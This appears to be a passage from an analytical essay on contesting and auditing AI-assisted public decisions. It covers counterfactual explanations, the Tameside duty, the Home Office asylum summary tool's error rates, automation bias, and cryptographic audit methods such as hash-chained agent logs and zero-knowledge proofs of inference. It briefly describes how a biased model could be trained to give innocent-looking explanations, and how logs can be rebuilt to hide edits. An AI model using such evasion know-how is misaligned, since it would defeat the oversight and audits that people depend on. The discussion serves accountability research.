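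Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. This is most convincing for ignored evidence, because Article 22 expressly protects a person's right to give their view. A right to demand reruns or a count of models that disagree is less certain, because the Court of Justice gave the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet* no such means of checking.

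Access to evidence seems to matter more in court than an explanation does. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 168 court cases about algorithmic decisions and found that the main obstacle was lack of access to evidence in 75% of them and not knowing the reason for the decision in 7%. But people who never learn why they lost a benefit may be less likely to sue, so court cases probably understate the second problem.

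### How far a counterfactual can take a claimant

An explanation that is too weak to overturn a decision may still justify a review. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should reverse the decision. They argue that a claimant should only have to meet the lower standard, by showing a serious possibility of error.

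Counterfactuals are most useful in discrimination cases. If a rejected job applicant learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white, they have learned something about their own case, not just about a similar one. The model's use of race was wrong whether or not its prediction was accurate. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set ethical objections aside and considered only factual errors.

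But someone has to test the right counterfactual, and changing one characteristic at a time can miss it. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that rejects a woman who is not white and would still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept her if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

Counterfactuals are much less useful for finding ordinary mistakes. Suppose a bank rejects a mortgage application because it recorded the applicant's debts incorrectly. A counterfactual about her debts might alert her to the error, but one about her savings would not. The bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

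Sometimes the claimant also needs expert knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause a buildup of iron in the body, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" is useful only if he or someone advising him knows this.

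Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose and run several counterfactuals of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model. The woman in the housing case could ask what her score would have been without the tip, with regular earnings, or with a different nationality, so the council could no longer pick only the answer that suited it.

This repair is sensible, but it has drawbacks. Case workers are expensive, and people could use unlimited queries to copy the model or infer other people's data, so Huang and Grote accept that the council would have to limit queries. They do not suggest a limit and have not tried the scheme in practice. They also assume that the model makes the decision alone. If an official signed the refusal, the claimant would also need to know how the official used the score.

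### Where explanations remain useful

Even critics of post-hoc explanations accept that they help with debugging. If a SHAP explanation attributes much of a claim's score to its reference number, a developer will suspect a fault in the data. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. For debugging, that means measuring how well the corrected model performs on new cases. A misleading explanation would waste the developer's time, but the test would still show whether the correction worked.

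Explanations may also be more reliable across many cases than in one. Katakam used five methods to rank the facts in two real datasets, on income and credit card default, by their average importance. Katakam then tested each ranking by neutralising the top-ranked facts, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it lost. The five methods performed almost equally well, differing by only about 2%. An auditor could therefore have some confidence in a finding that anonymous tips are among the strongest influences on a council's scores, even if the figure for any one claimant is doubtful.

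*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses explanations from many cases to look for unequal treatment of different groups. SHAP and LIME gave similar results on its artificial data, though SHAP was more stable. The theorems of Günther and colleagues imply that a pattern found this way cannot prove how a complex model treats everyone else. An auditor can still use the pattern to choose which fact to test directly, but would need explanations for thousands of people, and those explanations are themselves sensitive data.

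Defenders can also cite the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which requires an understandable account of the procedure, not proof that the result was right. The council could meet much of this standard with the kind of counterfactual the Court suggested: "A report about your household contributed to your score. Without it, we would not have selected your claim for review." An official can check this by rerunning the model, and the claimant can understand it without knowing statistics. A SHAP value is harder to defend as an account of what happened, because it also depends on a method and a comparison group that played no part in the decision.

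Bordt and colleagues wrote before that ruling. Their objection to ambiguous explanations is weaker against a simple rerun, but their objection to selective explanations still applies. A letter that mentioned only the claimant's irregular earnings could be just as clear and true, and she would have no reason to ask about the neighbour.

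## Can the official who signs rely on what the system says?

Neither a reasoning trace nor a feature attribution can prove that a recommendation is sound, so the official in the housing case still has to decide how far to trust it. English law has long required officials to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before making a decision. This duty is especially important for assisted decisions, because the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover them.

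### A dispute about grammar schools

Lawyers call this rule the duty to inquire, or the *Tameside* duty, after *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1977). The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could select pupils in time, considered its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

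*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked two questions about this order. The first was whether the minister had addressed the right issue. That issue was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The second was whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. Lord Diplock considered that the minister had not informed himself adequately.

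In the housing case, the official should decide whether Mr Hall lives in the flat, not whether the model's summary is convincing. Reasonable steps would surely include opening the consultant's letter and probably asking the claimant about the car.

The duty is less demanding than it sounds, because courts apply it through a test of rationality. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court said that the authority is mainly responsible for deciding what to investigate and how far. The court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed, and the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it. A claimant who shows only that another inquiry would have been sensible will not win. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more it needs the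 relevant information.

An official who refused the claim without reading the letter would probably fail even this test, because the new address is central to the only point in dispute. An official who read the letter but did not visit the flat would probably pass.

### Does the duty cover the software?

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority must also check whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much checking is required depends on the statute the authority is applying and on how heavily its officials rely on the system. A council that uses a model only to sort its post would need to know less about it than one whose officials refuse claims based on its summaries.

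According to Huq, the legal scholar Paul Craig argues in the textbook *Administrative Law* that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and questions whether the ordinary rationality test is strict enough. Craig suggests that courts could review decisions more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can already be strict enough. If an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central to the decision, and deciding without that information may then be irrational.

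The two approaches could lead to different results. Suppose the council tested its summaries on 50 files before introducing them, found serious mistakes in four and went ahead. Under the ordinary test, a judge might well accept that a reasonable council could be satisfied with that result. Under closer review, the judge could ask why none of the 50 files contained a medical letter, or why the council accepted an error rate of 8% in decisions about people's rent. Huq's approach would be easier for a court to adopt because it needs no new standard, but it leaves claimants facing a high threshold.

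The individual official can't carry out most of this inquiry. Someone with forty claims to decide can't test a language model, and knows its error rate only if the authority has measured it and shared it. Legal responsibility stays with the authority, so it makes sense to expect the authority to do the testing. An error rate for AI summaries is a form of systemic information, and *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether people can use the *Tameside* duty, among other legal routes, to challenge public bodies that fail to collect such information.

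The law here is unsettled. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave a lecture on the ways in which judicial review is and is not yet suited to scrutinising AI (Sales 2025). Huq makes an academic argument, which a court would have to accept before an official could be said to have broken the law by trusting an untested tool.

### What the asylum caseworker reads

The Home Office's 2024 trials of two asylum tools show what this inquiry might involve in practice. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results. One tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and is meant to help caseworkers get to know a case, or return to it, more quickly.

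In the trial, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the tool technically simpler, and some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved. Johari (2026) considers the lack of references legally important, because the caseworker gets no sign of where the summary departs from the transcript. If an applicant said that police detained her twice and the summary mentions one arrest, nothing on the page would prompt the caseworker to check.

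The applicant can't check either. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that applicants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary. Anna Turley, who became the responsible minister in summer 2026, wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claim. The applicant is the person most likely to notice that the second detention is missing, but therefore doesn't know that there is a summary.

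Most of what the public has learned about the tools since their introduction comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026 after a six-month investigation. The group relied on eleven parliamentary questions, two ministerial letters and six responses to freedom of information requests. It found that the Home Office had not published the instructions it gives the summary tool, had released its data protection assessments only in redacted form and had no plans for an independent audit. Neither tool was on the government's public register of algorithms. Illingworth quotes the department's explanation that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records "retrospectively".

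Somebody also asked the Home Office for material on how it had evaluated the pilots, and it refused. The ICO upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The Home Office had cited personal information as one of its reasons, but the ICO based its decision on two others, the protection of policy-making and of information given in confidence. An applicant arguing that the Home Office had not inquired properly into its own tool would find it hard to get the evidence.

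### 45 failures in 203 checks

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. The 45 failures are 22% of the total, matching the rate in Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news report on the investigation. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of them failed.

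With a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* checks is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For *p* = 0.222 and *n* = 203 this is 5.7 percentage points, so the true failure rate would probably lie between about 16% and 28%. The result also depends on which summaries one counts:

| What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Range with the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the first review, out of all 203 | 22.2% | 16.5% to 27.9% |
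| Failed the first review, out of the 184 with a known result | 24.5% | 18.2% to 30.7% |
| Failed the second review, out of all 203 | 14.8% | 9.9% to 19.7% |

Open Rights Group concludes that the tool now makes more errors than in the pilot, when specialists rejected 9% of summaries. That may be true, but the comparison is weak because the bottom of the range from the second review, which may be the more reliable one, is barely above 9%.

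The two checks also seem to have used different standards. In the pilot, specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Since then, according to Illingworth, a summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score on that does not make it fail. A summary that omits the second detention could therefore pass if the rest is correct and the specialist still finds it useful. This difference could make the live failure rate too low.

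Open Rights Group also reports that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. Nobody outside the department can confirm this, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The figure comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by an estimated 70,000 cases (four months at an average of 17,515 a month). If only 20,000 of those cases had a summary, the share would be about 1%.

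The small share hardly matters for estimating the error rate, because a random sample of 203 gives almost the same margin of error whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. It matters more that the department has not explained how it chose the 203. The 22% figure is too high if specialists picked summaries that looked suspicious, and too low if they picked short and simple interviews. The margin of error covers only chance variation in a random sample, so it would not account for either bias.

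The small share matters a great deal for protecting applicants. If there really were 70,000 summaries and 22% were faulty, about 15,500 faulty summaries reached caseworkers, and the specialists identified 45 of them.

A sample of this size can also miss rare but serious mistakes. Suppose the tool reverses the meaning of an answer once in every 500 summaries, for instance by writing that an applicant was not a member of a banned party when she said she was. About 140 of 70,000 summaries would then contain such a mistake, but 203 random checks would have about a 67% chance (0.998²⁰³) of finding none.

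Small groups are hard to assess for the same reason. If 20 of the 203 interviews had been in one less common language and eight of those summaries had failed, the failure rate for that language would be 40%, with a range from 19% to 61%. An auditor could hardly tell whether the tool had a problem with that language. The department would have to deliberately check more summaries of interviews in that language.

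The policy search tool gets less scrutiny. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it after its introduction and that the department logs every question caseworkers ask it. But Electronic Immigration Network reports that Turley confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. An auditor could use the logs to see what a caseworker asked, but that helps only if somebody then checks the answers.

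### The Home Office's case

The Home Office's main defence is that a faulty summary does limited harm because caseworkers don't base decisions on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said caseworkers use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson added that the department monitors the tools regularly and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

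If caseworkers do behave this way, that is a good answer to a *Tameside* challenge. A caseworker who has read the whole transcript has the necessary information, whatever the summary left out. The decision would then not depend mainly on the tool's reliability, and a court would have little reason to call the decision irrational.

Caseworkers must read all the evidence, but Alsherif and Deen report that they do not have to verify the tools' output against the source. A caseworker can read 50 pages with the summary in mind and never check the summary against them. The department's monthly quality check covers whether caseworkers considered all the documents, but according to Illingworth it does not cover the summary.

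Illingworth also sees a conflict between two official claims, that caseworkers read everything and that the tool saves them 23 minutes. In the pilot, that saving was 32% of the average time caseworkers took to review transcripts, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth infers that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This seems too strong, because people can read faster when they already know what a document is about, and caseworkers told the researchers that the summary refreshed their memory and helped them find their bearings. Still, some of the saving may come from caseworkers skimming pages that the summary seemed to cover. The published figures don't show how much of the saving came from each, but a log of which pages each caseworker opened, and for how long, would help.

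Caseworkers also made many mistakes before the summary tool was fully introduced. According to ECRE's *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom*, the National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025. That rate can't be subtracted from the tool's error rate, because a faulty decision is different from a faulty summary. But a fair comparison would still be between the tool and hurried caseworkers who make mistakes without it.

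Appeals correct some of these decisions. ECRE reports that 39.5% of the 14,117 appeals that judges decided in 2025 succeeded, even though most appellants could not find a legal aid lawyer. But relying on appeals as the main check on AI summaries would be risky. Boughey (2026) observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that in Australia, language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A judge who doesn't know there was a summary also has no reason to ask for it.

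A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful. Electronic Immigration Network reports that, in the opinion's view, applicants could use it to challenge the decisions in their cases. It is the strongest legal criticism of the tools so far, but it is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a ruling, and it predates the results of the 203 checks.

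An outside inspection may follow. Bot Mutiny reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year. The inspector would not confirm that the tools are under consideration, but pointed to its finding last year that the effectiveness and reliability of one of them "were varied". An inspector could compare a few hundred summaries with their transcripts to look for what is missing, which applicants can't do.

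### A quotation from a case that does not exist

An official can also get the law wrong, which is the issue in a recent Canadian ruling. The Refugee Protection Division, part of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, cancelled a man's refugee status in 2024 after the government learned that a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing his former partner. He said he had known nothing about the conviction, and that the police force he used to work for had invented the charges in retaliation.

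The case depended on whether harassment was a serious enough crime to exclude him from protection. In *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, Mach (2026) reports that the board member answered this by quoting the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts consistently treat criminal harassment as a serious non-political crime. The decision did not name the case it quoted, and the sentence does not appear in any of the court's rulings.

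In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, Judge Angus Grant found several errors in the decision and sent the case back. The member had quoted what appeared to be a "phantom" decision as authority on the question that decided the case. Grant considered this more serious than a missing reference. In his view, forgetting to add the reference for a real ruling would have been inconsequential, and an accurate paraphrase without a reference would not have been much of a concern.

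Nobody has established that AI was involved, although the error looks typical of a language model. The question did not come up in the proceedings, and the judge said it was completely unclear how the quotation came into existence. The man's lawyer had reason to blame AI but does not believe it was responsible. He thinks the member was careless and misunderstood the large amount of case law that the government had supplied. The board says it directs its members not to use AI in their decisions. People sometimes ignore such directions, so AI use remains possible, but it would be unfair to cite the case as an example of AI error.

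The case is useful for officials who do use AI because the judge did not need to know where the sentence came from. If the housing official pastes in a paragraph from the language model that cites a non-existent rule about parked cars, the official could not defend it by saying that the model wrote it. The same distinction could help the official decide what to check first, since a made-up rule about when two people count as a couple could overturn the refusal, while a wrong paragraph number in the letter is embarrassing.

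### Do explanations help officials catch mistakes?

A reader can catch an invented quotation by searching for it, but catching an omission takes more effort. People who work with automated systems tend to put in less. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) defines automation bias as the tendency to use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Researchers first noticed it in cockpit crews. In government, it matters most where an official works alongside an automated process.

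DWP tries to prevent this bias in its advances model by not telling employees the score. That can't work for a summary, which is useful only if the official reads it.

An explanation might help by showing the official where to look. The official can check a statement like "The consultant's letter, page 2, gives a new address" in ten seconds. But an explanation might also make a bad recommendation more convincing. If the model writes four orderly sentences about the neighbour's call and the joint income, the official may feel that someone has already weighed the evidence.

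To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher has to count two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one. Overall accuracy is not enough. In this invented example, officials decide 100 claims, and the model is right about 80 of them:

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 75 | 79 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 5 | 1 |
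| Wrong recommendations accepted | 15 | 19 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The officials make 80 correct decisions with or without the explanation, but with it they catch only one of the model's 20 mistakes instead of five. They defer to the model more, and a study that measured only the quality of their decisions would report no effect.

The Home Office measured decision quality in its pilot of the summary tool. Sixty caseworkers had access to summaries in the first eight weeks and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Reviewers assessed a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion met the department's standard. None of the faults they recorded had to do with the tool. The pilot of the policy search tool, with 50 caseworkers using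 it and 30 not, had a similar result.

The pilots involved real officials deciding real claims, which makes them more relevant than a laboratory study with students. But they would probably not have detected a moderate effect. Even if reviewers had assessed all 429 logged cases in the summary pilot, and errors were about as common as the National Audit Office found, the difference between the groups would have had to exceed about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The reviewers assessed only a sample, so the real threshold was higher. The department chose the units because they were available, not because they were typical, and warned that small pilots could only indicate what would happen on a larger scale.

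The pilot also differed from everyday use in a way that may matter more. Technical specialists checked every summary before any caseworker saw one and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so caseworkers had few bad summaries to catch. The finding that decisions were no worse therefore applies when specialists check every summary, but the department now checks only a small fraction of them.

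The researchers checked for over-reliance by asking caseworkers about it, and in 11 interviews none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice when they take a mental shortcut. The survey was also small. The 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries appear to be six of 26 respondents.

Caseworkers have been able to report problems with the summary tool to a dedicated inbox since it was introduced. Illingworth found that the inbox received seven reports in four months, which is very few if close to 22% of summaries were faulty. Caseworkers may have noticed many more mistakes and only corrected them in their own notes, because writing an email takes time and doesn't benefit them, or they may have missed the mistakes. The department could find out by asking the caseworkers who used the 45 failed summaries whether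 they spotted the fault.

Experience probably affects how much a caseworker notices, and many have little. An inspection found that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the job, Electronic Immigration Network reports. Boughey mentions a worry about "cognitive surrender" among students, who may never learn to research and think critically if a language model does their assignments. The same could happen to a new caseworker who has never put together an applicant's story from a raw transcript, although students' essays are only indirect evidence.

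The pilots cannot show whether explanations help, because they did not compare two versions of the same tool. The policy tool gave references and the summary tool did not. Users of the policy tool said it gave them enough information and references for 82% of queries. But searching a policy library is a different task from reading an interview, and users may have been satisfied with the references without looking them up.

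The housing council could test this by writing 40 invented claims and a summary of each, leaving a decisive fact out of ten of the summaries. It would randomly assign officials to see the summaries with or without page references, then count how many of the ten omissions each group caught and how often each group distrusted a good summary. Since the claims are invented, they would contain no real person's diagnosis. Officials would have to work under their normal time limits, because almost anyone can find a missing address given enough time.

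## How can a record be checked by someone who may not read all of it?

A test with invented claims exposes nobody's diagnosis, but a reviewer needs the real record to examine the real refusal. The reviewer may not be entitled to read all of it, and has to know that the council did not alter it after the complaint arrived. A log is an ordinary computer file, so whoever controls the server can rewrite it. Cryptography can make such changes detectable without revealing the text, but the council still has to decide who may read which parts of the record.

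### Chaining the entries together

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the text is a single word or a thousand pages. Changing one comma gives a completely different value, and nobody should be able to find two texts with the same value.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 5 in the housing log shows that the official opened only the model's summary. After the claimant complains, somebody edits the entry to show that the official opened the consultant's letter too. The hash of entry 5 no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. To hide the edit, they would have to change entry 6 and every entry after it.

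Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the hash chain so that it is consistent with itself, and the last entry is unprotected because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested both weaknesses in *Agent Flight Recorder*, using a log of 10,000 actions by AI agents. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed the change at every position except the last. It never exposed a consistently rebuilt log, which the researchers could detect only by comparing it with hashes they had published elsewhere beforehand.

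The council therefore has to give a hash to someone it doesn't control. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation can rewrite, and estimated the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 entries. They accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if everyone already agrees on whom to trust. A council could email one hash to its external auditor every evening and print the latest hash on each refusal letter. The council could still alter that day's entries until it sent the email.

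The recording itself added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, so time and storage are poor reasons to leave a log unprotected. But Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes.

### Checking one entry out of eight

With a hash chain, a reviewer needs the whole log to check it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the reviewer check a single entry. Suppose the record of the housing decision has eight entries:

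1. the payslips
2. the consultant's letter
3. the note of the neighbour's call
4. the model's summary
5. the list of documents the official opened
6. Mr Hall's health condition
7. the score
8. the refusal letter

The council hashes each entry, which gives *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then hashes these values in pairs, so that *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value is left. The council lodges this value, called the root, with the auditor.

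Later, the auditor wants to know whether the official opened the consultant's letter. The council hands over entry 5 and three hashes, *h*₆, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₂₃₄. The auditor calculates:

- *h*₅ = H(entry 5)
- *h*₅₆ = H(*h*₅, *h*₆)
- *h*₅₆₇₈ = H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)
- root = H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the lodged root, the auditor has confirmed that entry 5 is the one the council originally logged, without reading the payslips or the letter. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the log. For a million entries, the auditor would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

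### Why a diagnosis needs a random number

The auditor now holds *h*₆, the hash of the words "multiple sclerosis". Anyone who has *h*₆ can hash every condition in a medical dictionary and look for a match. An ordinary laptop can do this in less than a second, so hashing a short personal fact does almost nothing to hide it.

The council can prevent this by generating a random value *r* for each entry and storing H(*r*, entry) instead. If *r* is 32 bytes long, there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, far too many to try. The council keeps *r* with the entry and reveals it only to people who may read that entry.

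Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an auditor can verify an entry in their system without learning anything about its content. But they hash the plain text and mention no random value, so the claim holds only for entries whose content nobody can guess. Their system also leaves the time of each action and the name of the tool readable, so a query to a register of disabled drivers would reveal something about Mr Hall even if its content stayed hidden.

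Random values also make deletion easier. Once the council no longer needs the diagnosis, it can delete both the text and *r*. The remaining hash can't then be used to guess the diagnosis, but the rest of the tree can still be checked.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each entry with its own key, so the council could give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. Software derives these keys from a shared batch key, so deleting one entry's key does not erase the entry for good unless the council also destroys or replaces the batch key. Anyone who obtained the batch key under a court order could read the entire batch. The researchers sensibly leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, since the readable details that remain may still identify someone.

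### Committing to a rule in advance

A hash with a random value is a simple form of commitment. A commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the content, and binding, so that nobody can later pass off different content as the original (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, *ExpProof*, 2025).

An authority can commit to its decision rule as well as its records. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposed this to guarantee procedural regularity, meaning that an authority fixes its rule in advance and applies the same one to everybody. In January, for example, the council could publish a commitment to its scoring model and the review threshold of 0.70. If it quietly used a threshold of 0.60 for one family in March, it could not make that threshold match the commitment. The public would not need to see the model, so the council could keep it secret from people planning fraud.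 *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) extended the idea to cases where both the records and the rules they must follow are secret.

Decisions that involve chance need a separate check. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US Diversity Visa Lottery, in which a random draw decides who may apply for a limited number of visas. An official who could repeat the draw in private might keep going until a friend won. A council could similarly run a language model until it recommended refusal, then log only that run. To prevent this, the authority can commit to one random value before an outsider supplies another. The computer combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

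A commitment ensures that an auditor who later looks for discrimination is testing the model the council committed to. It does not make the rule fair, since a council can commit to a discriminatory model.

### Proving a score without showing the model

Someone will eventually want to check that the council used the committed model. The council could open the commitment to a tribunal, but the tribunal would then see the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the council can instead show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the statement could be "The model we committed to in January gives this claim a score of 0.81." A council that had used a different model would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

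*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system for answering questions about a whole model. The model's owner publishes cryptographic commitments to the training data and the model, and proves that the model was trained on that data. An auditor can then ask a question, and the owner returns the answer with a proof that it is correct.

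The researchers tried this on image classifiers and a small film recommender. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film cost $0.42 for a rough answer and $10.59 for a more precise one. An audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. Verifying a proof took about 10 milliseconds. A council's auditor could use the same method to check whether anonymous tips raise scores more in some districts than in others, without receiving ten thousand files.

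ExpProof applies the idea to explanations, where an organisation might otherwise choose the settings that make a decision look best. The organisation fixes its model and the settings of LIME, the explanation method, in advance, then proves that it used them for each person. LIME tests randomly altered copies of a record, so the organisation and the customer each contribute a random value to stop the organisation from picking copies that suit it.

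Yadav and colleagues tested neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and forests of five or six decision trees, on data with 14 to 23 facts per person. These models are tiny, but a benefits score may not need a much larger one. For the neural networks with ordinary LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify. At 1.5 minutes each, generating proofs for 10,000 letters would take the test server about 250 hours.

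It is less clear that claimants would gain much. The proof shows that the council ran LIME honestly, but the explanation still can't establish that the decision about this claimant was wrong. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer can train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and ExpProof would certify those too. The proof also doesn't hide personal data that the explanation reveals, such as a partner's income.

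### Proofs for large language models

Cryptographic proofs for language models were very slow until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. The largest model in zkLLM's own tests had 13 billion parameters.

Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, with which a supplier commits to a model and then proves that a response came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a rival system and compared the two:

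| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |
| Hides the model | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |

Proving a text with Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a model normally takes to read its input. A council could easily pay 6.4 cents to prove a disputed refusal, but the delay and computing power might be too much if it did this for every letter it sends.

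The limits on length may matter more. The housing file might fit within Sable's 16,384 tokens, but a 50-page asylum interview transcript probably wouldn't. A default FlashProve proof would also cover only one token of a one-page summary. An optional setting checks every token, but more loosely. Even then, a reply that somebody has cut short passes as a shorter reply, so the proof would not reveal whether the paragraph about Mr Hall's new address had been cut off.

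Both systems also work on a modified version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. The council would have to use that version for its real cases, because otherwise the proof would cover a different calculation. Sable's version of one Qwen model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A benefits office would need to make a similar comparison on its own files.

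Song's alternative checks random samples of the unmodified model's calculation, and can cover hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. With its default settings, however, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens. At those settings it can catch a supplier that secretly switches to a cheaper model, but it doesn't protect against someone changing "approve" to "refuse", which may be a single token.

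Few authorities could ask for any of this today. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the evidence available in production is still the log, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not record requests to models unless the customer turns on logging.

### Auditing inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program that ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes evaluating grant applications this way, so that outsiders could check which model assessed an application without seeing the model. The paper dismissed zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for models of this size, but FlashProve and Sable disproved that claim about seven months later.

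Protected hardware could be more useful for audits of many cases. The council could load 10,000 complete files, and the auditor's program could compare each summary with its source and release only a table of error rates, so nobody at the audit office would read a diagnosis. Someone would have to check the program and its output before the table is released, because a table with one disabled claimant in a small village identifies that person.

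The arrangement requires trust in the chipmaker because, as Song points out, its security depends on the manufacturer's keys and software, and on the chip not leaking information indirectly, for example through its timing. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection its H100 chips offer, as noze notes. This may be acceptable to an auditor mainly worried about careless staff, but less so to one who suspects the organisation that owns the machine.

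*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits when nobody wants to trust hardware, and sampled checks for large, continuous volumes. The council would therefore compute a hash for every decision and produce a proof, which takes a lot of computation, only when somebody disputes a decision.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If the neighbour invented the story about the car, every hash would still match, and the proof of the 0.81 score would still be valid, because the model did give that score to the facts on file. Cryptography can show which call note the council used, but somebody has to investigate whether the note is true. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give a similar warning about deliberately corrupted training data, and Song gives one about the results of outside tools. If an income database returned the record of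 a different Mr Hall, the proof would still be valid, but it would cover the wrong income.

Protecting a reasoning trace does not make it more faithful. The hash shows only that the text is the same as what the council logged at the time, and a proof might show that the committed model generated it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave traces out of their log, partly for privacy and partly because suppliers may forbid customers to store them. A council that wants its traces protected would have to check its contract first and then add them itself.

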